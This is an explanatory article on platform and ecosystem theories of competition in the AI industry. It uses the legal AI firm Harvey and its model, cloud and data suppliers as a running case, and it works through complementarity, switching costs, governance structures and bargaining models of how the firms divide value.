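# Platform and ecosystem theories of competition in AI: how orchestrators and complementors capture value

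## Platforms, ecosystems and the layers of the AI industry

Platform and ecosystem theories are a branch of strategy research and industrial economics. They deal with products that several independent firms make together, such as a phone and its apps, a games console and its games and, in recent years, most products that run on AI. The theories try to explain what holds these firms together and how they divide the money. Michael Jacobides of London Business School and his co-authors have written much of the recent work, including an early map of the AI industry.

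### The firms behind one legal assistant

Harvey sells an AI assistant that law firms and corporate legal departments use to research the law, review contracts and draft documents. By September 2026 it had more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue, as Ambrogi (2026) reported in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*. That is an average of roughly $130,000 a year per customer.

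Other firms do a good part of the work those customers pay for. Harvey's *Subprocessor List* (2026), a disclosure of the outside companies that handle customer data, listed nine companies in April. Microsoft and Amazon supply both cloud computing and AI models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supply models, and ElevenLabs adds voice. Two smaller firms, You.com and Parallel, search the web. The ninth is the legal publisher LexisNexis, which says that it answers questions inside Harvey from its collection of US case law and statutes and that it checks the citations.

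The list leaves out firms that never handle customer data, so the full chain is longer. Harvey has also trained its own model, Tenet. It started with Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters others can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Harvey then trained it further on legal tasks with Fireworks, a company that runs training systems, using about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. Mercor helped build the data sets written by human experts.

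Harvey collects the customer's payment, but it has to pay its suppliers, and they have to pay theirs, so its revenue doesn't show how much is left at each stage. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the surplus should go to the layers above and below the model companies, because those companies' customers can switch instantly while each of their suppliers is a monopolist in its own layer. On that view Harvey, in the layer above, is well placed.

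Many others think general models are improving so fast that nobody will need a specialised product on top of them. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, an April 2026 essay by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports this as a common objection to Harvey, though Roberts and Wilkins do not claim to know whether it is right. In the same month, the law firm Freshfields signed directly with Anthropic, for 5,700 employees. The two camps disagree about how easily model developers and the companies building on their models could do without each other, and most of the theory is an attempt to make that question precise.

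### The basic terms

*Value creation* is what a product is worth to the customer minus the cost of the resources used to make it. *Value capture* is the share of that jointly created value that one firm keeps as profit. Suppose a contract review from Harvey is worth $500 to a law firm, and the computing, data and labour behind it cost $100. The review creates $400 of value. At a price of $200, the law firm keeps $300 of that value, and Harvey and its suppliers divide the other $100. Better chips might raise the total to $450 without increasing Harvey's profit.

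A *platform* is a shared technology or marketplace, such as Apple's iOS, on which other firms build products or reach customers. A *complementor* is an independent firm, such as an iPhone app developer, whose product makes the platform or ecosystem more valuable. The *orchestrator* is the firm that sets the rules and interfaces. An orchestrator that also owns the platform is called the platform owner.

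An *ecosystem* is a set of firms that no single firm fully controls and whose products depend on one another in specific ways. This definition follows *Towards a theory of ecosystems* (Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer, 2018), which emphasises that the dependence must be specific. Tea needs a cup, but any cup will do, so the potter and the tea merchant have no reason to coordinate and do not form an ecosystem.

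They also distinguish ecosystems from ordinary supply chains. In a supply chain, one firm assembles the parts and sells the result, whereas in an ecosystem the final customer chooses among the parts, and the producers set their own prices and designs within common rules. Harvey has features of both. A law firm that licenses Harvey does not pick the Nvidia chips underneath, so that part of the arrangement looks like a supply chain. But the firm does decide which document store or deal database to connect to Harvey, and that part fits the definition of an ecosystem much better. People in the industry use the word "ecosystem" for both.

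### Network effects and two-sided markets

Some products become more useful as more people use them. Jacobides and colleagues use the fax machine as an example of a *direct network effect*, because each owner gains when others own one too. Ten machines connect 45 pairs of owners, and an eleventh adds ten more pairs. An *indirect network effect* works through complements, such as the apps for a phone. A phone buyer gains little directly when a stranger buys the same phone, but more buyers attract more developers, whose apps the buyer wants.

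Economists call a platform that connects two such groups a *two-sided market*, and its pricing can look odd. For example, suppose 100 lawyers use a marketplace of add-ons for legal software. A new add-on would be worth $2 a month to each lawyer beyond what they pay for it, and would bring its maker $1 a month per lawyer. It costs $150 a month to run. The maker would earn only $100, so it stays away, even though the add-on would create $300 of value a month. If the platform owner pays the maker $60 a month to join and raises each lawyer's monthly fee by $1, the maker earns $160, enough to cover its costs. Each lawyer is still $1 better off, and the owner collects $100 in extra fees and keeps $40 after paying the maker. An owner who charged both sides in proportion to cost would miss this arrangement. Only the owner can move money from one side to the other, which is one reason its position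 is attractive.

The vocabulary is popular, but how much of this applies to AI is less clear. A lawyer gains nothing obvious when another lawyer uses the same model. Harvey has tried to create a network effect with Shared Spaces, a product in which law firms and their clients work in one system, so that each firm that joins gives its clients a reason to join. But a network effect depends on people using the product, and the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession essay also reports that many lawyers whose firms hold licences barely use Harvey.

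People often cite a different loop, in which using an AI product generates data that improve it. This is learning, and it can favour large firms just as strongly, but it works only if the provider may train on those data. That is a serious restriction in legal work. Harvey states that it used no customer data to train its models.

### Three lines of research

Ecosystem research has grown from several starting points. Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer collected the papers in leading management journals with "ecosystem" in the title or abstract, grouped them and checked the grouping with text analysis. They identified three lines of work, which they admit overlap.

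One line of research centres on a single firm and defines its ecosystem as every organisation that affects the firm, its customers or its supplies. David Teece, a main contributor, saw the ecosystem as the environment a firm has to watch and adapt to. Marco Iansiti and Roy Levien stressed the shared fate of its members and the "keystone" firm that keeps the community stable. By this definition, Harvey's ecosystem would include regulators and law schools as well as Microsoft. This breadth helps a manager scan for threats but is less useful for working out who gets paid. Jacobides and colleagues found that this work explains little about how the firms adapt to one another and offers limited evidence on what keystone firms do.

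Ron Adner starts instead from an innovation and asks what else must be in place before the customer benefits. Adner and Rahul Kapoor distinguish components, which the innovating firm needs to build its product, from complements, which the customer needs to use it. A good innovation can fail because a partner supplying either one is late. Ray's *What the Hyperscaler Race Teaches Managers About AI Strategy* (August 2026) applies this distinction to AI, with the largest cloud and technology companies in the central role. Chips, memory and electric power are components, while redesigned office routines and AI-ready devices are complements. Ray's example of a product missing a complement is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In April 2026 it had 20 million paid seats, about four percent of some 450 million commercial seats. Ray blames workplaces that have not reorganised around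 Copilot. That may be right, but the figure would look the same if customers found it too expensive or not good enough.

The remaining line of research, which Annabelle Gawer and Michael Cusumano did much to establish, studies platforms. It defines an ecosystem as a platform's owner and its complementors, who connect through technical interfaces and gain access to the platform's customers. Its researchers ask how open the interfaces should be, whom the owner should admit, and how rival platforms compete for the same complementors. Of the three lines, it is the most relevant to bargaining, because the owner sets the rules that complementors work under. Adner's approach better explains why a product stalls when nobody is misusing power.

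### The layers and what passes between them

Analysts usually depict the AI industry as a stack. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* divides it into five segments: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data, foundation models (the large general-purpose models) and applications. The brief does not list AI agents separately, but these systems, which use software and services to carry out multi-step tasks for a user, have become distinct enough to need their own segment.

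| Layer | What it passes on | Firms in Harvey's case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia |
| Cloud | Computing time, and resold access to models | Microsoft, Amazon, Google |
| Data | Case law, worked examples by experts | LexisNexis, Mercor |
| Models | Answers on request, or downloadable parameters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot |
| Applications | A working tool for one profession | Harvey |
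| Agents | Finished tasks | Harvey's legal agents, Anthropic's Claude |

Each layer of the industry pays the one that supplies it. Cloud companies buy chips, install them in data centres and rent out the computing time. A model provider, a company that develops general-purpose models and sells access to them, rents that time to train a model and then continuously to run it. It sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and commonly charges by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. An application firm adds what the profession it serves needs, which for lawyers means security controls and links to the law firm's own files. Agents change the volume of use more than the order of the layers. The OECD notes that an agent uses far more tokens per task than a single question does, so a customer's spending on models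 can rise while the price per token falls.

Trade between AI companies doesn't always follow the layers of the stack. In 2025, Harvey added Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and Google's Gemini through Vertex, Google's equivalent, according to Harvey's *Subprocessor Update FAQs* (2025). A year later it listed Anthropic as a direct supplier in the United States, while customers who had their data processed elsewhere could still get Claude through Amazon or Google. The same model can therefore reach the same application directly or through a cloud company, which can ask for a share of the revenue. Concentration also differs by layer, and is greatest in chips and cloud.

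### The map of 2021

In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, published before ChatGPT's release, Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon (2021) divided AI activity into enablement (chips, data storage and processing), production (the platforms and software libraries developers use to build AI) and consumption (the use of AI in a particular industry).

They found that a few large technology firms controlled most of enablement and production, and that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent were present in nearly every layer. These "AI giants" also used their AI in their own search, shopping and advertising businesses, which paid for much of the research. The other firms fell into four types. AI-powered operators such as Uber built AI mainly for themselves. Creators adapted the giants' generic tools for clients. Traders resold and integrated AI without improving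 it, and takers bought AI they could not develop themselves.

The evidence behind the map is decent for a description but thin for anything stronger. It comes from semi-structured interviews (37 according to the article, 32 according to its *Online Appendix 1*), a 2020 survey of over 3,000 managers, and a review of about 30 client projects. Most of the material came from the Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy with its own AI practice; Candelon ran its research institute and Jacobides advised it. The interviewees came largely from the consultancy's own staff and from companies that use AI, such as H&M, DHL and Walmart. Baidu and Google Cloud were the only big sellers of AI platforms interviewed. The survey also asked managers in many sectors about their experience with AI, so it is good evidence on consumption. The finding about who spans the layers rests on the article's interpretation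 of the industry rather than on revenue figures.

Still, Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon foresaw that a few firms might soon train all the large language models while an ecosystem of complementors fitted them to particular uses, as Harvey does. They cited an estimate that training a single model may have cost $10 million. They expected the few firms to be the giants, which had the libraries and platforms, and did not anticipate that OpenAI and Anthropic would be among them. These two firms make general models and sell them to all comers, but did not start from a cloud business or a search engine. None of the five types describes them well. "Creator" comes closest, but creators in the 2021 scheme get their generic AI from the giants.

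There are now many independent model developers. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, though this count starts too late to show when the industry departed from the 2021 picture. The number offering the best quality at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and included both newcomers and established technology firms. But the OECD still finds many leading digital firms in several layers at once, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon are all on Harvey's list. Independent model providers now form a layer between the giants' data centres and the application firms, and rent much of their computing from the giants.

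### One firm in several roles

Orchestrator and complementor are positions in a relationship, not types of company, and a firm of any size can hold several at once. In June 2026 Harvey announced a Connector Library that lets customers connect outside tools such as the document systems iManage and NetDocuments, the data room Datasite and the storage service Box. Harvey is the orchestrator in this relationship because it decides what the library supports, and the tool makers are its complementors.

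Anthropic meanwhile offers Harvey as a connector inside Claude and warns users that it does not control the tools outside developers make available. Harvey is also one of 20 connected programs in Claude for Legal, according to the ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers*. When lawyers call on Harvey from inside Claude, Anthropic is the orchestrator and Harvey is a complementor. The roles reverse when lawyers open Harvey and get an answer from Claude, because Anthropic is then a supplier that Harvey might replace.

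Microsoft supplies Harvey with cloud computing and models, and since March 2026 Harvey has been integrating its product into Microsoft 365 Copilot and Word, where most legal drafting takes place. LexisNexis sells legal answers to Harvey's users and, as LexisNexis (2026) discloses, buys AI functions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI both invests in Harvey and supplies it, and The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes Tenet as a model meant to replace OpenAI's in Harvey's product. Harvey calls Tenet a research preview and has not yet brought the work into production, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) presented Harvey as a customer for its new model. The Next Web's claim that Harvey has stopped renting the thing its business depends on is therefore overstated.

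Harvey's power relative to a partner therefore depends on the partner, and is likely to differ between Microsoft and iManage. Four of the smaller partners, iManage, NetDocuments, Box and Datasite, are in Harvey's library and also connect to Claude for Legal, so neither Harvey nor Anthropic can promise lawyers a connection to their files that the other lacks.

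## When complementary products tie firms into an ecosystem

iManage connects its document store to both Harvey and Claude, and nothing obvious stops it from adding a third AI product. A link of this sort gives one firm a hold over another only if breaking it would be costly. In their 2018 article, Jacobides and colleagues tried to explain where that cost comes from, and why firms accept it without merging.

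### Why some complements need coordination

The argument starts from modularity. A product is modular if its parts connect at a few well-defined points, so that the maker of one part can change it without consulting the makers of the rest. A developer can rewrite an iPhone game without consulting Apple, provided the game still uses the phone's interfaces correctly. Modularity lets separate companies make the parts, but it doesn't make a system open to everyone. Apple keeps some parts of its system to itself, opens some to suppliers, and opens others to outside developers who meet strict criteria.

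Separate parts alone do not make an ecosystem, though, as the example of tea and cups showed. Electricity is a more important case because almost every factory needs it, yet factories rarely have to design their products with the power company. Jacobides and colleagues call such complements generic and think ordinary markets handle them well enough.

Firms need to coordinate when their complements fit only particular partners' products. Coffee and coffee machines were generic complements until Nestlé put the coffee in proprietary Nespresso capsules and encouraged manufacturers such as Krups and Braun to design machines around them. Krups then had a reason to care how well Nestlé's coffee sold. Nestlé created this dependence deliberately, and Nespresso became one of its most profitable units.

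Firms in an ecosystem have to coordinate even though nobody owns the whole system. An older theory, transaction cost economics, deals with pairs of firms. If a supplier has to build something that only one buyer can use, the buyer can later force the price down, so the two need a careful contract or a merger. Apple could hardly negotiate such a contract with each of its millions of developers, so it offers the same rules to everyone who takes on the role of developer. Developers still decide what to build and, within a range, what to charge. Toyota decides what it buys from each supplier and at what price, so Jacobides and colleagues classify its suppliers as a supply chain rather than an ecosystem, even though they are separate companies that have specialised closely in serving Toyota.

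Orchestrators don't always plan their ecosystems. Apple fought the hackers who wrote the first iPhone apps until Steve Jobs realised that he could regulate their work and profit from it.

### Unique and supermodular complements

Jacobides and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependence between products. One is *unique complementarity*, in which product A does not work without product B, or at least is worth more with B than with any substitute for B. This dependence can be one-way, as when an iPhone app needs iOS but iOS works without almost any particular app. It can also be two-way, as with the two ends of a pipeline. Teece calls this co-specialisation.

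*Supermodular complementarity* is a matter of quantity: having more of A raises the value of having more of B. Let v(a, b) be the value that people get from an amount a of one thing and an amount b of the other. The two are supermodular complements if, whenever a₂ is larger than a₁ and b₂ is larger than b₁,

v(a₂, b₂) − v(a₁, b₂) ≥ v(a₂, b₁) − v(a₁, b₁).

The left side is the value the extra A adds when there is a lot of B, and the right side is the value it adds when there is little. If a is the number of apps, b is the number of phone users, and each app is worth $2 to each user, then a second app adds $2,000 of value with 1,000 users and $6,000 with 3,000 users, so the condition holds.

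Rearranging the terms gives the same condition with A and B exchanged, so if more users make an extra app more valuable, more apps must also make an extra user more valuable. Yet Jacobides and colleagues write that supermodularity can run in one direction only. Both statements can be true if each party has its own v. Advertisers on a social network gain when more people join, while those people gain little or nothing from more advertisements. Working out who has power over whom requires these separate values, which the total does not show.

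The condition is also easier to satisfy than it looks. It holds even for tea and cups. It also holds for an app that is useless without a phone, so it doesn't separate supermodular complements from unique ones. Most of the paper's examples of supermodular complements are cases where value grows with the number of participants, as in a network. The inequality also doesn't show whether a firm could replace one partner with another. To find that out, an analyst has to compare what A is worth with B to what A is worth with the best substitute for B, after subtracting the cost of switching, and most of the theory's practical use lies in this comparison.

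### Fungibility and attachment

An investment is *fungible* if its owner can redeploy it elsewhere at little cost. Suppose a studio spends $500,000 on a game for one console, with $400,000 going to story, art and music that would work just as well on a rival console and $100,000 to code that runs only on the first. To switch, the studio would have to write another $100,000 of code. If the rival offers the terms the studio has now, the current console maker can worsen those terms by roughly $100,000 before the studio gains by leaving. If the studio had spent $400,000 on the code and $100,000 on everything else, the console maker could worsen them by roughly $400,000.

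Besides reworking its software, a firm that moves to another ecosystem may have to adapt to different membership rules and work out how to coordinate with new partners. The more of its earlier effort it would have to repeat, the more firmly it is tied to its current ecosystem.

Jacobides and colleagues expect low fungibility to make existing members, who would lose a lot by leaving, more eager for the ecosystem to succeed and so easier to align. They also expect it to deter outsiders, who would face the same loss if they joined and later left. An orchestrator therefore has to court complementors while its ecosystem is growing. Once the ecosystem dominates, complementors join without being courted, and value may be split less evenly.

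Firms can also lower fungibility deliberately, even if they are not the main orchestrator. Google ran Android, but Samsung and Motorola began letting important app developers connect in ways specific to their own phones, so that the developers would lose something if they neglected those phones.

### Platforms without ecosystems, and the reverse

The same test can separate a platform from an ecosystem. Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer (2020) argue in *Distinguishing between Platforms and Ecosystems* that a platform needs supermodular complements, which may be generic, while an ecosystem needs non-generic complements, whether or not they are supermodular.

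Tinder is a platform because each person looking for a date gains from a larger pool. But the draft argues that it has no ecosystem, because writing a profile is hardly an investment in Tinder and the average user of dating platforms is on 2.7 of them. The draft reaches a similar conclusion about 4G phones. Makers of handsets, SIM cards and network equipment invest in compatibility, but they follow an open standard and don't need to deal with one another. When the draft appeared, the 5G standards were still unsettled, and rival coalitions were forming around different versions.

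Uber is a less clear case. A driver who moves to Lyft has to change a sticker and learn some rules, so the tie is generic. But Uber has offered drivers health insurance and fuel cards, which give them more to lose by leaving. Jacobides and colleagues conclude that being an ecosystem is a matter of degree, which they call "ecosystemicity".

Regulation can weaken lock-in. They argue that the European Union's second Payment Services Directive removes firms' chance to lock customers in, because it makes financial data portable and systems open, leaving firms with only generic complements. That overstates the directive's reach, since it covers payment accounts and a bank can still tie customers in through a mortgage.

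If the boundary is a matter of degree, the classification depends on how much adaptation an analyst thinks is enough, and Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer have not been consistent. In 2018 they described Amazon's marketplace as supporting an ecosystem, because sellers adapt their stocking and shipping to Amazon's requirements. In 2020 they listed those same sellers among the participants in a platform without an ecosystem. The published version, *Externalities and complementarities in platforms and ecosystems* (2024), softened the distinction. In it they wrote that a platform usually comes with an ecosystem, and that how sharply the two differ depends on how tightly one defines them. This is probably a better description of the world, but it is less precise than the earlier draft.

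### Two products built on the same model

Jacobides and colleagues developed these ideas mainly from phones, consoles and marketplaces, so applying them to language models takes some inference. The simplest case is a program that sends a customer's email to a model and gets back a two-sentence summary. The program needs a model, which makes the complementarity unique in one direction, but several models would do. The developer can change provider by editing the address and account key in the code, adjusting the instructions and checking a sample of summaries. Models respond slightly differently to the same instructions, so the complement is only nearly generic, though it is much closer to electricity than to a Nespresso capsule.

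Suppose a firm sells banks a tool for reading loan contracts. It has paid lawyers to mark up thousands of contracts and has tuned one provider's model on them, which means training it further so that its parameters change. It has also run a long evaluation, and two banks have certified the tool for use with that version of the model. All this cost $2 million. The marked-up contracts and the test questions, which cost $1.2 million, would be just as useful with another model, assuming the firm has the right to use them there. The firm would have to repeat the tuning, the test runs and the certification, which cost $800,000. So even a firm whose product seems tied to one model may be able to keep more than half of its investment if it switches.

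It also matters who creates each part of the tie. The model provider controls the tuned parameters if they stay on its servers. The banks control the certification. They approved what they tested and may have no interest in binding anyone to the provider. A bank could make the relation more generic without the provider's agreement by approving any model above a set score.

An application firm becomes more attached to a provider when it builds on functions that only that provider offers, such as its own system for storing files or running agents. It becomes less attached when providers accept the same format for calls, when an intermediary translates between them, or when a newer model does the job without any tuning. The extra cost of leaving also drops when a provider retires an old model. The loan-contract firm, for example, would then have to test and certify its tool again even if it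 stayed.

Open-weight models complicate the theory. Harvey would have to repeat its two months of training for Tenet if it switched from Kimi K3 to another base model. But Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, can't switch off or reprice a copy that Harvey already holds. Harvey's investment therefore ties it far more to the model than to the company it would bargain with. The specificity of an investment doesn't by itself establish who has power over whom.

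The loan-contract tool may not belong to an ecosystem, because the bank that buys it does not choose the model it runs on. It isn't part of a supply chain like Toyota's either, because a small application firm cannot dictate what a model provider makes or charges. The connectors in Claude for Legal fit the definition of an ecosystem better, though how strongly they tie their makers to it depends on whether they also work with other products.

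### Adner's starting point

In *Ecosystem as Structure*, Adner (2017) starts with the value proposition, the promise made to a customer, and asks which parties must act to fulfill it. He defines an ecosystem as the "alignment structure" of those parties. They are aligned when they agree on who does what and who hands work to whom, and are content with their positions. Adner contrasts this with the common approach of starting with a central firm and including everyone connected to it.

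His main example is Michelin's PAX tyre, developed in the 1990s, which let a driver continue for 125 miles at up to 55 miles per hour after a puncture. Michelin formed an alliance with Goodyear and signed up major car brands. But the tyre clamped to a special wheel, and garages needed new equipment to repair it. They had little reason to buy that equipment before many cars used the tyres. Without equipped garages, drivers got little benefit from the tyre, and car makers had little reason to fit it. Even garages that could do the work earned more by replacing a PAX tyre than by repairing it. Michelin had abandoned the product by 2007.

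Jacobides and colleagues can explain part of this, since the repair equipment was a specific investment. They use PAX as an example of an ecosystem without a platform. Adner's approach is better for identifying the garages. Michelin had no direct dealings with them. Car dealers were independent and usually ran their workshops as separate businesses, though it was easy to assume that car makers would get the garages to take part through the dealers. Adner would treat the bank departments that certify the loan-contract tool in much the same way, because the tool can fail if they refuse, and the model provider may never have spoken to them.

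The two definitions also draw different boundaries. Adner uses the example of Zipcar, an hourly car rental company that needed parking permits from the city in Boston but from the local college in Hanover, New Hampshire. He counts these as two ecosystems, though the company and its business model are the same. Jacobides and colleagues would instead ask whether anyone had made an investment that was hard to move. They exclude generic complements, but acknowledge that a broader definition may be better for warning managers about partners they have overlooked.

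Adner's account is somewhat circular because he defines a successful ecosystem as one in which everyone is satisfied with their position. After a failure, an analyst can always find someone who was dissatisfied. The approach can be tested, and is therefore useful, only when someone lists the parties and their incentives before the launch.

Adner also treats leadership as something firms dispute. He cites Google and Visa in mobile payments, where each had a credible claim to lead and neither wanted to follow. In their 2024 article, Jacobides and colleagues study the same market before Apple Pay, when established firms from several industries failed to build a common platform because they could not agree on how to share the value.

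### Why one firm controls some ecosystems

Clough's *Governance Structures and Coordination Trade-offs* (2026) tries to explain when a single firm ends up in charge. Clough treats the rules between firms as communication channels and examines how well each one helps the firms agree on a common interface.

Under *opt-in governance*, a platform owner announces its terms and complementors accept them or stay away. A small application firm that signs up online for access to a model is usually in this position. Under *reciprocal governance*, two firms talk and adjust to each other. Under *consensus-based governance*, three or more firms decide together, as in a standards committee.

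Opt-in governance is fast because only the platform owner proposes a design. In Clough's simplest game, two firms gain only if they choose the same one of two designs. If both propose a design at random, their proposals match half of the time, so they need two rounds of messages on average. If only one firm proposes, one round is enough. But the platform owner then hears nothing from its complementors, who may know which design would work better. Complementors may also put off a costly investment until they know that others will commit. Committees are slow, but they let members share what they know and assure one another that they will commit.

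Clough combines these forms of governance into four types of ecosystem and compares them with a single integrated firm. The table shows how well he thinks each handles rapid change, uncertainty about interdependent choices, and customers who want many different products.

| Arrangement | Example | Rapid change | Uncertainty | Varied demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm controls a platform | Apple's iOS | Strong | Weak | Strong |
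| Members jointly control a platform | Debian, an open-source operating system | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| One hub with separate alliances | A car maker and its partners | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Groups of firms with no hub | Airports and aircraft makers | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| One integrated firm | BlackBerry in its early years | Strong | Strong | Weak |

No arrangement is strong at coordinating change, producing variety and pooling knowledge all at once, a problem Clough calls a trilemma. Apple can change iOS quickly and leave thousands of developers to serve unusual tastes, but it has no good way to pool what those developers know. An integrated firm can gather information from its divisions and give them orders, but it won't produce as much variety.

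The scheme also implies a sequence. A new technology that changes quickly and leaves everyone uncertain favours integrated firms. If the uncertainty then fades while change stays rapid and customers want variety, Clough expects a hub with alliances to emerge, and later a platform controlled by one firm. He finds this pattern in personal computers, from early integrated makers through IBM to Windows. On the internet, where the uncertainty lasted longer, shared standards prevailed.

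Clough's framework is hard to apply to AI. He mentions generative AI as an industry whose managers have competing visions of its structure, but he doesn't place it within the framework. Two of the three conditions are plainly present, since models change within months and customers range from law firms to game studios. The third is uncertainty among firms about how models, agents and other software should fit together. If that uncertainty persists, every arrangement has a serious weakness and the framework doesn't indicate which will prevail. If it has mostly gone, we should expect model providers to control the platforms. Nobody has measured this uncertainty, so both readings remain open.

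Clough also considers an arrangement well suited to its setting if it creates at least as much total value as the alternatives. But a powerful firm may prefer an arrangement that creates less total value if it gets a larger share. Jacobides and colleagues say that firms shape ecosystems to extract value as well as create it, and their account seems more realistic on this point.

### Prediction or classification

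The 2018 article predicts that industries that become more modular will develop more ecosystems, and that members with less fungible investments will be easier to align but harder to recruit. The first prediction is hard to test because firms often make a product modular because they want an ecosystem. If the two rise together, either could have caused the other.

In this theory, supermodular complements should also make an ecosystem more resilient. Yet Symbian, the phone operating system associated with Nokia, had 67 percent of the smartphone market and still lost to Android. The theory allows for competition to overturn even these ecosystems, and attributes such outcomes to differences in governance, organisational efficiency and co-specialisation. That explanation may well be right, but it came after the event. Because the theory allows for both survival and collapse, it needs a way to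 predict which to expect.

A more basic problem is measurement. The 2024 article cites Thomas and Autio's objection that researchers have not yet defined "ecosystem" in a way that allows robust measurement and testing. If the only evidence for a specific complementarity is that the firms have stayed together, the complementarity can't explain why they stayed. Clough has a similar problem with classifying platforms. He says iOS and Android market shares from 2009 to 2012 are consistent with his view that a platform controlled by one firm gets an early lead and a shared one catches up. The comparison supports his view only if early Android was shared, but Jacobides and colleagues describe Google as the hub of Android, with clear rules for everyone else. The two accounts may describe Android at different times.

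The best quantitative evidence here comes from *Value Creation Tradeoff in Business Ecosystems*, which covers 244,034 iPhone apps launched between 2008 and 2015. Complementary technologies specialised to the iPhone helped create more value than those available across several ecosystems, but they were more likely to hold an app's performance back. This supports the premise that specialisation has benefits that make its drawbacks worth accepting. It does not show whether specialised developers stayed longer or accepted worse terms, as the argument about attachment implies they would.

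A comparable test for AI would have to measure how closely firms are tied to a model before anything gives them a reason to leave. A researcher could take firms that make plain calls to a model and firms that have tuned and certified products on it, and estimate what each would spend to redo its work elsewhere. If the provider then raised its price by 20 percent, the firms making plain calls should leave sooner, and among the others, those with the lowest estimates should leave first. If the estimates did not help predict who left, then, contrary to the theory, low fungibility would not be what keeps firms in the ecosystem. The researcher would also have to allow for firms that tuned the model because it already suited them best, since they would be slow to leave even if moving cost nothing.

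## How the value firms create together is divided

The firm with the loan-contract tool would have to spend $800,000 to change models. Its provider can exploit that cost to worsen the terms, but the cost doesn't explain the original terms. To explain those, economists ask what each side could do without the other, and then what price the two would agree on.

### Added value as a ceiling

Brandenburger and Stuart (1996), in *Value‐based Business Strategy*, treated a firm, its suppliers and its buyers as players in a cooperative game, a kind of model that starts from what each possible group of players could achieve on its own. Let V(N) be the value that all the players create together, and V(N without i) the value the others could create if firm i disappeared. The *added value* of firm i is

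AVᵢ = V(N) − V(N without i).

Suppose a single law firm would pay $100 for a contract review, and there are no running costs. An application produces the review with model 1. For now, the law firm pays the full $100, which the application firm and its model provider divide between them.

If the application could produce a $90 review with model 2, provider 1 adds only $10. If provider 1 demanded $15, the application firm would keep $85 and could do better by switching to provider 2, which has no running costs and would accept almost any payment. If a review with model 2 were worth only $40, provider 1 would add $60 and could keep at most $60.

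A firm's added value is the most it can capture, not a prediction of what it will capture. The application firm's added value is $100 in both cases, because neither model earns anything without it. The better model's added value is $10 when the second model is good and $60 when it is poor. The two maximums therefore add up to $110 or $160, but there is only $100 to share. The application firm gets between $90 and $100 when the second model is good, and between $40 and $100 when it is poor.

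Brandenburger and Stuart show that the ceiling holds only under certain conditions, mainly that the parties are free to make other deals. An application firm that has signed an exclusive contract with provider 1 can't use model 2, the $90 alternative, until the contract ends.

Application firms are weaker when more of them compete for the same customer. If two identical applications compete for the law firm and only one model is available, each application has an added value of zero, because the other could produce the $100 review without it. The model provider can then take all $100. If the two applications had different customers, they would not be rivals, because a model can serve many applications at once, and each would add $100 with its own customer.

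Game theorists have other ways to divide the $100. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a case with one seller and two buyers. When the buyers are identical, the seller gets everything in the *core*, the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. The *Shapley value*, which averages what each player adds over every order in which the players might join, gives the seller two-thirds and each buyer one-sixth. In the example, the provider would get about $67 and each application firm about $17, including the one that does no work. A provider has little apparent reason to pay an application firm it doesn't need, so the core seems the better guide when firms can freely undercut each other.

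### Bargaining within the limits

With one application and one provider, each has an added value of $100 and the ceilings say nothing about the split. John Nash proposed a solution in 1950. Let S be the value to be divided, x_A and x_P the shares of the application firm and the provider, and d_A and d_P what each gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product

(x_A − d_A)(x_P − d_P)

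as large as possible, given that x_A + x_P = S. When both sides care only about money, this works out as

x_P = d_P + ½(S − d_A − d_P).

Each side gets what it would have had anyway, plus half of the extra value that the agreement creates. In a simple example, a provider and an application firm can earn $100 together. If neither can earn anything alone, each gets $50. If the provider could earn $60 with its own application, the agreement creates only $40 of extra value, so the provider gets $60 plus $20, and the application firm gets $20.

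Strategy discussions often use this 80/20 result, but it depends on an assumption about what the $60 is. Later economists modelled the haggling. One side makes an offer, the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer, and both lose time with every refusal. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that the outcome of this bargaining approaches the split given by Nash's formula as the pressure to agree becomes very small, if the analyst chooses the right disagreement point.

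An option that a firm can take up only by walking away is usually the wrong baseline for dividing the value, because it changes the split only if it is worth more than the firm would otherwise get. Suppose a provider and an application firm create $100 together and would split it equally. If the provider could leave and earn $60 from its own application, the application firm has to offer $60 to keep it but has no reason to offer more, so the split is 60/40. If the provider's own application would earn only $45, its threat to leave is not credible, and the split stays at 50/50.

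In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton had people bargain to test two predictions about outside options. The rule that an option matters only if the bargainer would actually leave performed well against the conventional formula, which they called naive. This is decent evidence about individuals following set rules, but companies negotiating a long contract may behave differently.

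The 80/20 split is correct if the provider earns the $60 while the dispute goes on. In Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's example of a strike, the disagreement point should be what the employer and the workers live on during the strike. A provider is in this position if its own legal product is already on sale and the law firm would use it during the dispute, but not if the provider would have to abandon its partner before it could serve the law firm. People call both alternatives outside options, but they lead to different splits.

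| What the provider could earn alone | Split if it earns this during the dispute (provider/application) | Split if it must walk away first (provider/application) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| $45 | 72.50/27.50 | 50/50 |
| $60 | 80/20 | 60/40 |
| $90 | 95/5 | 90/10 |

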